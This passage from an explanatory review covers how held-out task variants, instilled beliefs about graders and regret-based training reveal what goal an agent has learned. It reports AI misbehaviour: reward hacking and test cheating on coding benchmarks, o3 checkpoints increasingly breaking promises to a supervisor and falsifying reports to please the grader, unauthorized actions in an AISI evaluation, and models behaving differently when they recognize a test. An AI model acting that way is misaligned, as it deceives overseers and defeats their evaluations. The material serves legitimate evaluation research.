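They mainly aimed to prove that a task is contradictory before an agent attempts it. One language-model agent translates the specification into a formal program without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. The proof checker Lean then checks whether any code could satisfy both translations. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, the method proved a conflict in 51.1% of the altered tasks. A proof applies to the original task only if the translations are accurate, and a manual audit found that 52 of 60 proofs represented their tasks faithfully.

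Simply asking GPT-5.6 Sol whether the specification and tests conflicted worked less well. Even with a majority vote over five answers, it classified 39.8% of the altered tasks as free of conflict, compared with 8.1% for the formal method. A tester therefore can't rely on a language model's answer to confirm that a variant contains the intended contradiction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

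Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare a model that seeks its grader's approval to the CoinRun agent that ran right. They separated approval-seeking from the intended goal by changing what the model had learned about its grader, rather than by changing the task.

The experiment used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat some false claim as true. The claims here were about coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

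The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

| What the model does | First copy | Second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Comprehensions | Loops | +100 points |
| Follows users | Loops | Comprehensions | −100 points |
| Always writes comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | 0 |

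In the variants described so far, the tester changes the scene and leaves the agent alone. Here the tester gives both copies the same tasks and prompts and varies only their beliefs. Because the extra training means the tested copies are no longer quite the original model, the results apply to the original only if that training changed the intended beliefs and little else.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives two reasons for not stating the grader's preference in the prompt. The model might not believe the statement, or it might recognize a test and choose whatever it thought the tester wanted. The documents also never show an AI system following the grader, because the model could then just imitate that system.

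Teaching the model only about the grader's preferences did not show which party it was trying to please. A model trained on documents saying the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. In early experiments, models trained to please one party changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Giving the grader and another party opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

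### The trend over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding-style features and two directions of preference, for a total of 144.

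Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the other party was users, leadership or the law. The increase was clear on short Python problems and mixed on longer programming exercises. In the control pairs, which left out the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

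In a test of honesty, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a task but could get access only by promising a supervisor not to use it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. Another set said that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
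|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed leadership would have done the opposite, breaking its promise more often when leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the documents had most of their effect when they said that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

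To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

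The most serious alternative explanation for the trend is that later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents. They mentioned the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning. When the researchers kept only the responses that recalled those claims correctly, the gap still grew. But this filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's responses on many tasks, so it is a weak control. The other factors the researchers checked, such as response length, did not explain the trend.

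A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might not be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might not have recalled the documents while coding. The researchers had to adjust their method repeatedly before it gave reliable results. The trend also comes from a single training run.

### Inconsistent answers and missing skills

Many benchmarks also alter or repeat a question without separating any goals. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they met a stricter standard, four correct answers to every question in a group, for only 85.8% of groups.

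A failure here is weak evidence about the model's goal because every plausible goal requires the same answer. A model that wants to help the user and a model that wants the grader's approval should both try to count the mugs correctly, so the separation between the goals, in the sense used for choosing variants, is close to zero.

The pattern of errors also looks more like unreliability than a wrong goal. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on the four questions in a group were unrelated, it would pass 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of groups. It passed 80.5%, so failing one question barely predicted failing the others. Across all models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image.

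About 8% of the wrong answers were closer to following a proxy. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle, ignoring a detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. A tester could check for this with pairs of riddles that differ only in whether the well-known answer is correct.

Hidden tests can similarly confuse an agent's goals with its ability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. The researchers interpret the difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing the intended work.

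Some agents clearly did this, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorized test inputs. But an honest agent that could not make the parts of a database work together would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. If lack of skill accounts for part of the gap in *SpecBench*, that would help explain why weaker models had larger gaps there, while stronger models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*. Contradictory tests avoid this problem because a lack of skill makes an agent less likely to pass them.

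### Uncertainty about what is held out

Even a carefully altered task may not be new to a language model. The original SWE-bench problems and their fixes are public, and so is the code for *ImpossibleBench*, so models released since 2025 may have trained on either. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. This protects the exact questions, but a model may still have trained on the same kind of change, for example in a programmer's blog post about how to respond to contradictory tests.

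Comparing checkpoints from one run partly avoids the problem. The o3 checkpoints share whatever the model had learned before the earliest of them, so the grader gap must have grown because of something that changed during the run. Outsiders still don't know which tasks the run included or how often their graders rewarded something that users would not have wanted. Redwood's models give better control here because the people who trained them chose the tasks and the reward.

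Changing only one factor is also harder in text than in a grid. Kelly and colleagues tried to alter only surface details, such as names or the order of clauses. Of the 251 groups that were easy enough for people, they discarded 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or alterations that changed the task. They had selected questions and alterations that made at least one model fail, so their results do not measure how often ordinary rewording makes a model fail.

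Words and objects also carry associations for a language-model agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested such an agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. In another variant, a useless object that looked like a goal still influenced where the agent went. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games.

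The agent resembles the one in Keys and Chests that collected keys it could not use, but no generator code lists everything the language model has read about keys. A tester could replace the key with an unfamiliar object that has the same position and function, and see whether the agent still goes out of its way to reach the object.

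## What happens when variants are added to training

When an agent fails a held-out variant, an obvious fix is to train it on levels from that variant. If the coin is in the middle of some training levels, an agent that always runs right misses some of the reward, so training favors agents that look for the coin. This often works, but the variant can then no longer test how the agent behaves in a situation it hasn't trained on.

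### How much of the variant is enough

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied how often the training generator placed the coin at random. When it did so in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, agents ran past the moved coin to the end of the level far less often. More random placement reduced the failure further.

The maze agents described earlier relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region at the top right in training. The region's size ranged from 1, the corner itself, to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

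In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues similarly limited the coin's range, placing it at random in the last part of each CoinRun level and varying where that part began. On average over 10 training seeds, agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere in it. An agent trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it probably reached moved coins by accident.

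The 20% result is better evidence of generalization than the 2% result, because these agents had never seen a coin in the first four fifths of a level. It is less clear why a narrow range was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. One possible reason is that the view in CoinRun moves with the agent, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin in the middle. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese near the corner always appears in the same part of the picture. The two studies also used different training algorithms, and only Shah and colleagues' agents had memory.

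The parameter that needs more variety can be episode length rather than an object's position. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields to protect itself. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

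### From 0.001% to 10%

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the necessary share over a much wider range. They mixed levels from two generators. One mostly produces non-distinguishing levels, and the other mostly produces distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce return. The share of distinguishing levels, α, ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Each trained agent then played 256 levels from the second generator.

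Ordinary training draws its levels from a fixed mixture, a method known as domain randomization. Agents trained this way pursued the proxy unless variants made up at least about 10% of the levels in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In the corner maze, an agent plays about 1.6 million levels during training, assuming 256 new ones per cycle. If 1% of these are variants, the cheese is away from its usual place in about 16,000 levels, which was still too few.

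Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods described below were after 200 million.

The share of variants needed in training also depends on how noticeable the proxy is. When the agent received one grid showing the dish instead of the usual six, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares. A developer therefore cannot assume that the 2% from CoinRun or the 10% from the corner maze will be enough for another game.

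### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems that help explain why rare levels have so little effect and what kind of training could increase that effect. As before, R is the intended goal, P the proxy, V expected return and G regret. A share α of training levels and a share β of later levels are C-distinguishing.

The first theorem concerns training that maximizes average return. Suppose that returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which

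Vᴿ(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ Vᴿ(π′; Λ_train) − ε

Vᴾ(π; Λ_deploy) = max_π′ Vᴾ(π′; Λ_deploy)

Vᴿ(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ Vᴿ(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

A policy can do well enough in training to count as a success, pursue the proxy perfectly afterward, and lose more than βC under the intended goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. In training, it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. After training, it loses more than C on a share β of levels. With α = 1%, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy passes in training and then loses more than 0.45 on average.

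The second theorem concerns training that minimizes regret on the worst possible distribution of levels. If a policy π satisfies

max_Λ Gᴿ(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ Gᴿ(π′; Λ) + ε

then

Vᴿ(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ Vᴿ(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

Λ can be any distribution over the available levels. Because the policy sees the whole level, one policy can in principle act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the later one. This bound does not depend on the share α, so it holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mixture.

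The first theorem shows that average return permits misgeneralization, but not how likely a network is to learn the proxy. The second assumes that training gets close to the minimum. It covers only levels that the search for the worst case can reach, and the reward must be correct on those levels. If the agent cannot see the whole level, the guarantee is weaker, because some regret may be unavoidable.

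### How an adversary finds the rare levels

In practice, a program called an adversary searches for levels on which the agent's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, works as follows:

1. The generator produces new levels from the training mixture. The agent plays them without learning, and the adversary estimates its regret on each.
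2. The adversary keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer that holds 4,096.
3. The agent trains on levels from the buffer, with a preference for those with high regret.
4. The adversary updates its estimates for those levels, and the process repeats.

An untrained mouse has high regret on almost every level. As it learns to reach the corner, its regret falls toward zero on levels with the cheese in the corner, and those levels drop out of the buffer. Levels with the cheese elsewhere still have high regret, so they fill a growing share of the buffer. The mouse then trains mostly on levels where going to the corner earns little, and it learns to go to the cheese.

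This method runs two rounds of new levels for each round of training, so the adversary examines about 3.1 million levels in the corner maze. If 0.1% of them have relocated cheese, that is about 3,100 levels, enough to fill three quarters of the buffer, although levels this rare would hardly affect ordinary training.

The other method, ACCEL, also edits levels from the buffer. It makes 12 small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. In this way, one maze with relocated cheese can lead to many similar ones.

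All the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization in the corner maze at a variant share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL did best when a search algorithm calculated the highest possible return on each level exactly, and was then very robust in all three games, even at 0.001%. The extra robustness doubled the time for a run in the corner maze, from about 40 minutes to 80.

Choosing levels with low return instead of high regret does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner maze, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the buffer in most conditions, and the agents played badly even on ordinary levels.

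### Levels the adversary misses

At a share of zero, the replay method has no levels with relocated cheese to replay, and the main version of ACCEL cannot create any because its edits leave the cheese where it is. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even at a share of zero. But someone had to write that edit, which means they had already identified the cheese's position as the parameter to vary.

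Regret estimates can also be wrong. Outside simple games, nobody can calculate the highest possible return exactly, so a practical adversary uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made the adversary choose levels poorly. Levels with ten keys and three chests offer few chests to open, so an agent rarely gets a high return on them by luck. Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.9, but the agent has never scored above 1.5 and now averages 1.4. Its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is 0.1, so the adversary discards a level the agent still needs to train on. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

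In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) address both problems. They study mazes in which a few levels are much harder because a locked door blocks the only route and the agent must first find a key. Replay fails in larger mazes of this kind because a random generator rarely produces useful levels. They instead train a generator that creates each part of a level only when the agent first sees it, which gives the generator more immediate feedback on its choices.

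They also propose a new estimate of regret. The agent's critic predicts future return, and the estimate compares the agent's expected result with the critic's highest prediction along the agent's path. If the critic predicts 0.9 at a junction and the agent then wanders away and earns nothing, the agent could probably have earned at least 0.9 on that level. This estimate improved every method they tried, and combining it with their generator helped most in large environments.

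These experiments measured skill at solving mazes, and the method might work less well when the agent has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate did not noticeably respond to the coin, so it might not reflect the reward lost by missing one. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid impossible levels. A mouse that always ignores relocated cheese would never solve some solvable mazes, so the adversary would exclude the levels that reveal the proxy goal.

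An estimate can also be too high. *PROWL* (2026) describes an adversary that looks for situations where a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, makes mistakes. In successful runs, regret rose as the adversary found hard cases and fell as the model learned from them. In one setting, regret stayed high because the adversary had learned to thrash the camera, which caused large errors but taught the model nothing useful. Regret that never falls may therefore mean that the adversary is exploiting its score.

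### Repairing an agent that has already learned the proxy

Most of these experiments included the changed levels from the start of training. A developer who discovers a failure later may prefer to continue training the existing agent. This takes less compute but may leave the old goal partly in place, as it did in the agents that Brown and Young trained on one object and then another. When the two objects shared a feature, those agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

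Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each object's value depends on its features. Training on a goal changes the model's internal values w only in the direction of that goal's features:

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here φ marks the features of the goal, S describes how readily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others, and 1/τ is the value that the goal reaches by the end of training. If we ignore S, start every feature at 0 and set 1/τ to 2, training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 1 each. Training next on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each and leaves blue and diamond unchanged. If the second goal is a red diamond instead, it already has a value of 1 from its shape. Training adds only 1 more, split equally between the two features, so diamond rises to 1.5 and red reaches only 0.5.

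A version of the model without training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of their preferences. The experiments did not test proxies based on position. Still, they are a reason to retest a repaired agent with the old proxy available, for example with the coin in one direction and the end wall in the other.

### What a pass measures after the repair

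Once coins appear throughout the training levels, a test with moved coins is an ordinary test on new seeds. It is still useful for checking whether the agent has learned what it practiced, but it no longer shows how the agent behaves when the coin is somewhere training never put it. The same applies to RageVLA, the robot policy trained on randomly placed objects.

Whether a variant still tests the agent's goal depends on the range of levels that could appear in training, including any that an adversary's edits could create. A coin halfway along the level is still a test for an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20%, but not for one trained with coins everywhere. A mirrored level would still be new to the second agent if every training level started at the left, and the agent might have learned to look for coins only to its right. A blue coin would also be new if all the training coins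 were yellow.

Once a variant is added to training, failures on it are also more informative than passes. If the agent still fails, either the repair has not worked or the agent lacks the necessary skill. A pass mainly shows that training was effective on the range of variants it covered.

### Keeping some variants in reserve

A developer who expects to make repairs should set aside some variants before training begins. The reserve should contain changes that nobody will use to train agents or to choose between them. A plan for CoinRun might look like this:

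| Set | Levels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yellow coins in the rightmost 20%, start on the left | Training the agent |
| Development | Yellow coins 40% to 80% of the way along | Frequent tests; can move into training after a failure |
| Reserve | Yellow coins in the first 40%; mirrored levels; blue coins | One final test, after all other decisions |

When a parameter varies in training, holding back some of its values tests whether the agent can extend a pattern it has practiced. The mirrored levels and blue coins are a harder test because they change parameters that stayed constant in training. For a parameter with ordered values, Kirk and colleagues suggest training on two separate ranges and testing in the gap between them. Withholding combinations of familiar values also works if the intended goal and a plausible proxy would lead to different behavior on those combinations.

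Some recent studies of robustness to changed physics divide their settings this way. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses three sets of 20 settings each, one for training, one for tests within the usual ranges and one for tests outside them. It reports a separate average for each set over 10 training seeds. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) adds a mixed test, in which one parameter, such as gravity, is outside its training range and another, such as string length, is within it. These tests measure skill under new physics, but the same division would work for testing goals.

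Using the reserve to choose between agents makes it a less reliable test, even if no agent trains on it. Suppose a developer has 20 agents that each take the coin 80% of the time, and tests each one on 100 reserve levels. By chance, the best will score about 87%. Retesting that agent on new levels from the same variant would correct the figure, but not the bias from picking an agent that happens to handle blue coins and might fail on green ones. After a reserve variant has influenced a decision, it belongs in the development set, and the developer needs a new one.

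### When a public suite becomes a target

The same thing happens to a published suite on a larger scale, as many teams adjust their methods to raise their scores on it. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, warns that agents can overfit the evaluations and get misleadingly high scores. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same researchers, argues that results often come from methods tuned to a very small set of environments. It proposes parameterized generators, so that a method has to cope with a range of problems.

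Generators make it harder to tune a method to particular levels, but a public generator has public parameters. Anyone who knows that a test suite moves the coin can add levels with moved coins to training without copying any test levels. This is a sensible way to improve an agent, and it may produce one that looks for coins. But the agent's score on that suite is then no longer evidence of how it handles changes its developers did not prepare for.

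A suite's maintainers can slow this down by publishing the code and some example variants while keeping other parameters private, and by replacing private variants after teams have seen detailed results on them. Hiding only the parameter values gives limited protection, because a team can guess that a hidden test moves objects and train on every position. At least some hidden variants should therefore change a parameter that the public ones leave alone. Teams can help by publishing the range of every parameter in their training levels, including later training stages and automatic edits, so readers can work out which variants were still new to the agent.

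Shah and colleagues point out that the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before an agent is deployed. Their example is a scheduling assistant that learns to book restaurant tables before a pandemic and keeps booking them when its user would rather meet by video. Its developers could have varied the restaurants, times and guests in training without including a pandemic, and a held-out set built from the same list of parameters would have left it out too.

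## What passing the tests shows about the learned goal

An agent can pass every held-out variant and still have learned something other than the intended goal, because a pass is evidence only against proxies that would have made the agent fail.

### Updating on a pass

Suppose a tester thinks a CoinRun agent may have learned one of three goals, and assigns illustrative probabilities of 0.5 to reaching the coin, 0.3 to moving right and 0.2 to reaching yellow objects. A held-out variant puts the usual yellow coin on a side platform in mid-level, where an agent that moves right touches it by accident 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume that agents with either other goal always reach it.

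Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after a pass:

new probability = (old probability × chance of a pass with that goal) / (sum of the same product over all the goals)

For reaching the coin, this is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.5/0.73 ≈ 0.68

The table continues the calculation for more levels. Its last row adds a level with a blue coin in the middle. An agent that seeks yellow objects finds none there, so we assume it runs right and also touches the coin 10% of the time.

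| Levels passed | Reach the coin | Move right | Reach a yellow object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One yellow coin in mid-level | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Two yellow coins in mid-level | 0.71 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Any number of yellow coins in mid-level | at most 0.71 | approaches 0 | at most 0.29 |
| One yellow coin and one blue coin, both in mid-level | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The first pass rules out moving right, which makes both coin-seeking and yellow-seeking more probable. The odds between them stay at 5 to 2 in favor of coin-seeking however many yellow coins the agent collects, because both goals lead it to collect them. If it collects a single blue coin, the odds rise to 25 to 1. When the agent would pass under every goal on the list, passing changes none of the probabilities. For example, a robot that ignores its instructions will still pass a test that rewords them.

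A failure can be much more informative. Suppose that agents seeking coins or yellow objects miss the mid-level coin 5% of the time, for example because they die on the way. One failure then lowers the probability of coin-seeking from 0.5 to about 0.08 and raises the probability of moving right to 0.89. If the tester sees the agent run past the coin unharmed, the evidence for moving right is even stronger.

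The calculation also assumes that the list of goals is complete. Suppose the tester assigns a probability of 0.1 to unlisted goals, reduces the other probabilities by a tenth, and assumes that the unlisted goals would pass every test. The yellow and blue coins together then raise the probability of coin-seeking to only 0.79, and further tests aimed at the listed proxies can never raise it above 0.82. In practice, some unlisted goals would fail some variants by chance, which is a reason to include a few variants that change a parameter without targeting a particular proxy.

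### Where the starting probabilities come from

One way to estimate the starting probabilities is to ask which goals are easier for a network to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post summarizing a summer school discussion, suggests that training tends to find the simplest goal that succeeds. A simple goal may fix fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network would produce it. For instance, going to the end of the level is simpler than picking up the coin and then going to the end.

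The post cites a game in which trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. Across 256 training runs, agents first learned to chop trees regardless of how many were left, and only later learned to stop when few remained. This shows that simple behavior can come first and that training can later replace it. A commenter on the post proposes studying the order in which networks learn things instead of counting parameters. The post's contributors call their ideas guesses and did not run experiments to test them.

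A better estimate would come from other agents trained in the same way. If 30 out of 100 such agents ran past a mid-level coin, 0.3 would be a reasonable starting probability that the next agent will too. This works only for proxies that some variant has already exposed. For example, nobody could count agents that seek coins separately from agents that seek yellow objects until someone tested them with a blue coin.

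### Whether enough variants can establish the goal

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the HackAtari researchers say they believe an agent trained only on the original game is likely to be aligned with the intended task if it solves enough variations. They also warn that agents may overfit to the benchmark's particular changes as it becomes popular.

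Passing tests on more kinds of variants can give stronger evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal, because each new kind rules out the proxies that disagree with that goal on it. Any remaining proxy has to agree with the intended goal in more situations, so it may need a growing list of exceptions, such as seeking coins unless they are blue and to the left. If training favors simple goals, such proxies are unlikely.

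However, the argument depends on how much the variants differ, and their number is a poor measure of that. HackAtari has more than 224 variants for over 33 games. Two of the Space Invaders variants shift the player's shields to the right, one by a single pixel and the other by three. Passing both variants rules out little more than passing the three-pixel one alone. An agent that has learned a simple proxy, such as seeking yellow objects, can also pass any number of variants that keep every coin yellow.

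Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about identifying goals from behavior. They concede that objectives other than the ones they propose might explain what their agents did, and they ran the permeable-wall test to distinguish between two candidates. For their purposes, showing that a plausible proxy existed was enough, because a researcher can show that an agent has the wrong goal without knowing exactly which wrong goal it has. The same uncertainty matters much more when an agent passes, because showing that it has the right goal requires ruling out all the wrong ones.

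### Networks that may not have a single goal

All of this assumes that the agent has one goal. Mini and colleagues conclude that their maze-solving network, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, pursues several goals depending on the context. They suggest that this may be a good description of policy networks in general. The comment on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* similarly describes training as teaching the agent rules of thumb instead of a goal.

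One reply is to define goals by behavior, as Langosco and colleagues do in their test for goal-directed paths. Under this definition, an agent can have a goal that isn't stored in a single place in its network. The goal can also be a combined one, such as reaching the cheese when it is close and the corner otherwise.

But if any combination is allowed, the reply explains nothing, because a reward function that gives a point for each action the agent takes would fit any behavior. A goal is a useful explanation only if it is simpler than a list of the agent's actions and correctly predicts what the agent will do in new levels. The maze network partly passes this test. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the training region alone predicted the network's choice in 77.5% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

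Including this possibility in the list of hypotheses matters more to a tester than deciding whether to call it one complicated goal or two simple ones. A network that seeks only nearby cheese would pass levels with cheese near the training region, so a tester who considered only cheese-seeking and corner-seeking could wrongly conclude from a few passes that the network seeks cheese anywhere. This is another reason to map success over the whole maze, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

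### Goals that agree on every level

If two goals lead to the same actions on every level the agent will ever meet, it makes no practical difference which one the agent has learned. This is true of rewards that differ only in scale, so no experiment needs to separate them. It is also true of coin-seeking and yellow-seeking in a game where every coin is yellow and nothing else is.

The objection holds as long as the generator used for testing also produces every level the agent meets later, with the same settings. Deployment goes beyond the tested range if a parameter takes an untested value, if familiar values occur in a new combination, or if something changes that was never a parameter, such as when a game update introduces silver coins. A robot moved from a simulator to someone's kitchen will meet objects and lighting that no generator produced, and nobody can list in advance everything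 users will ask of a language model.

The harm a surviving proxy does depends on how often it leads to different behavior from the intended goal. Suppose the agent has collected so many yellow coins in mid-level that the probability that it is a yellow-seeker has reached its limit of 0.29. After an update, 5% of coins are silver, and a yellow-seeker misses 90% of those. There is a 29% chance that the agent will miss 4.5% of all coins. That may be acceptable in a game but not in a system where each miss does serious harm.

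An agent's skill also affects which situations it can reach. The goals of moving right and reaching the end wall produce the same behavior only while the wall stops the agent. If the agent later learned to climb over the wall, the two goals would produce different behavior even with the same generator. Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations. Two goals that produce the same behavior today may therefore produce different behavior as the agent improves, and the consequences may be worse by then.

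### When a model recognizes the test

A capable language model has read about AI evaluations, so it may notice that a scene is unusual, conclude that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This is less of a concern for an agent that has only seen CoinRun levels, which has no plausible way to learn what a test is. Many held-out variants are conspicuous. A programming task whose tests contradict each other, for instance, could easily look like an experiment.

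In the Bayesian calculation, the tester would have to add another hypothesis, that the model pursues the intended goal only when it suspects a test. This hypothesis predicts a pass on every variant the model recognizes as a test, so passing those variants never makes the hypothesis less likely relative to the one that the model has learned the intended goal.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why models took unauthorized actions during an evaluation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), compares several models in simulated scenes. One developer's newer models misbehaved less often than an earlier one, but they also said much more often that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers therefore could not tell how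 much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

They distinguish test recognition from a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated, because a model that suspects an alignment test may misbehave less than it would in ordinary use, while one that thinks nothing real is at stake may misbehave more. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence when the model has reasoned that the scene is simulated, partly because some models also say their surroundings are simulated in ordinary use. Test recognition is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a pass than to discount a failure.

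Asking the model directly is not a good substitute for observing its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues found that most of the models they questioned often took a harmful action in situations where they said, when asked separately, that the action would do harm.

Studies differ on how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which editing a model's written reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a later study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had small effects at most. Both experiments changed only the written reasoning, so neither measures the effect of recognition that a model doesn't write down.

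*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model may therefore often mention that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise. The paper calls recognition the blind spot of any behavioral measure, and reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

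A tester can also vary how obviously a scenario is a test. The same conflict between a specification and its tests could appear once as an obvious puzzle and once in the middle of routine work on a large project. If the model follows the specification in the puzzle but the tests in the routine work, one possible explanation is that it recognized the puzzle as a test. The tester can check this by removing the differences between the two versions one at a time. Similar behavior in both versions is reassuring only if the routine version is convincing as real work.

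### Changing the network and predicting the result

When an agent's behavior is consistent with several explanations, evidence from inside the network can help. The tester forms a hypothesis about what some part of the network does, predicts how changing that part will affect behavior, and then makes the change. The RageVLA experiment applied the same idea to a policy's inputs by shuffling object positions.

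Mini and colleagues tried this on their maze network, which has about 3.5 million parameters. Besides replacing the activity of the channels that follow the cheese, they built a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's internal values for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. They made a corner vector in a similar way, using a maze and a version of it whose top right path reached higher. They then added each vector to the network's values, or subtracted it, and looked at what the mouse would do at the squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate.

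If each vector worked like a dial for one goal, turning it up should strengthen the matching behavior and turning it down should weaken it. The results from 100 mazes fit this only half the time:

| Change to the network | Prediction if the vector is a dial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Heads for the cheese less often | Much less often |
| Add the cheese vector | Heads for the cheese more often | No effect |
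| Add the corner vector | Heads for the corner more often | More often |
| Subtract the corner vector | Heads for the corner less often | No decrease |

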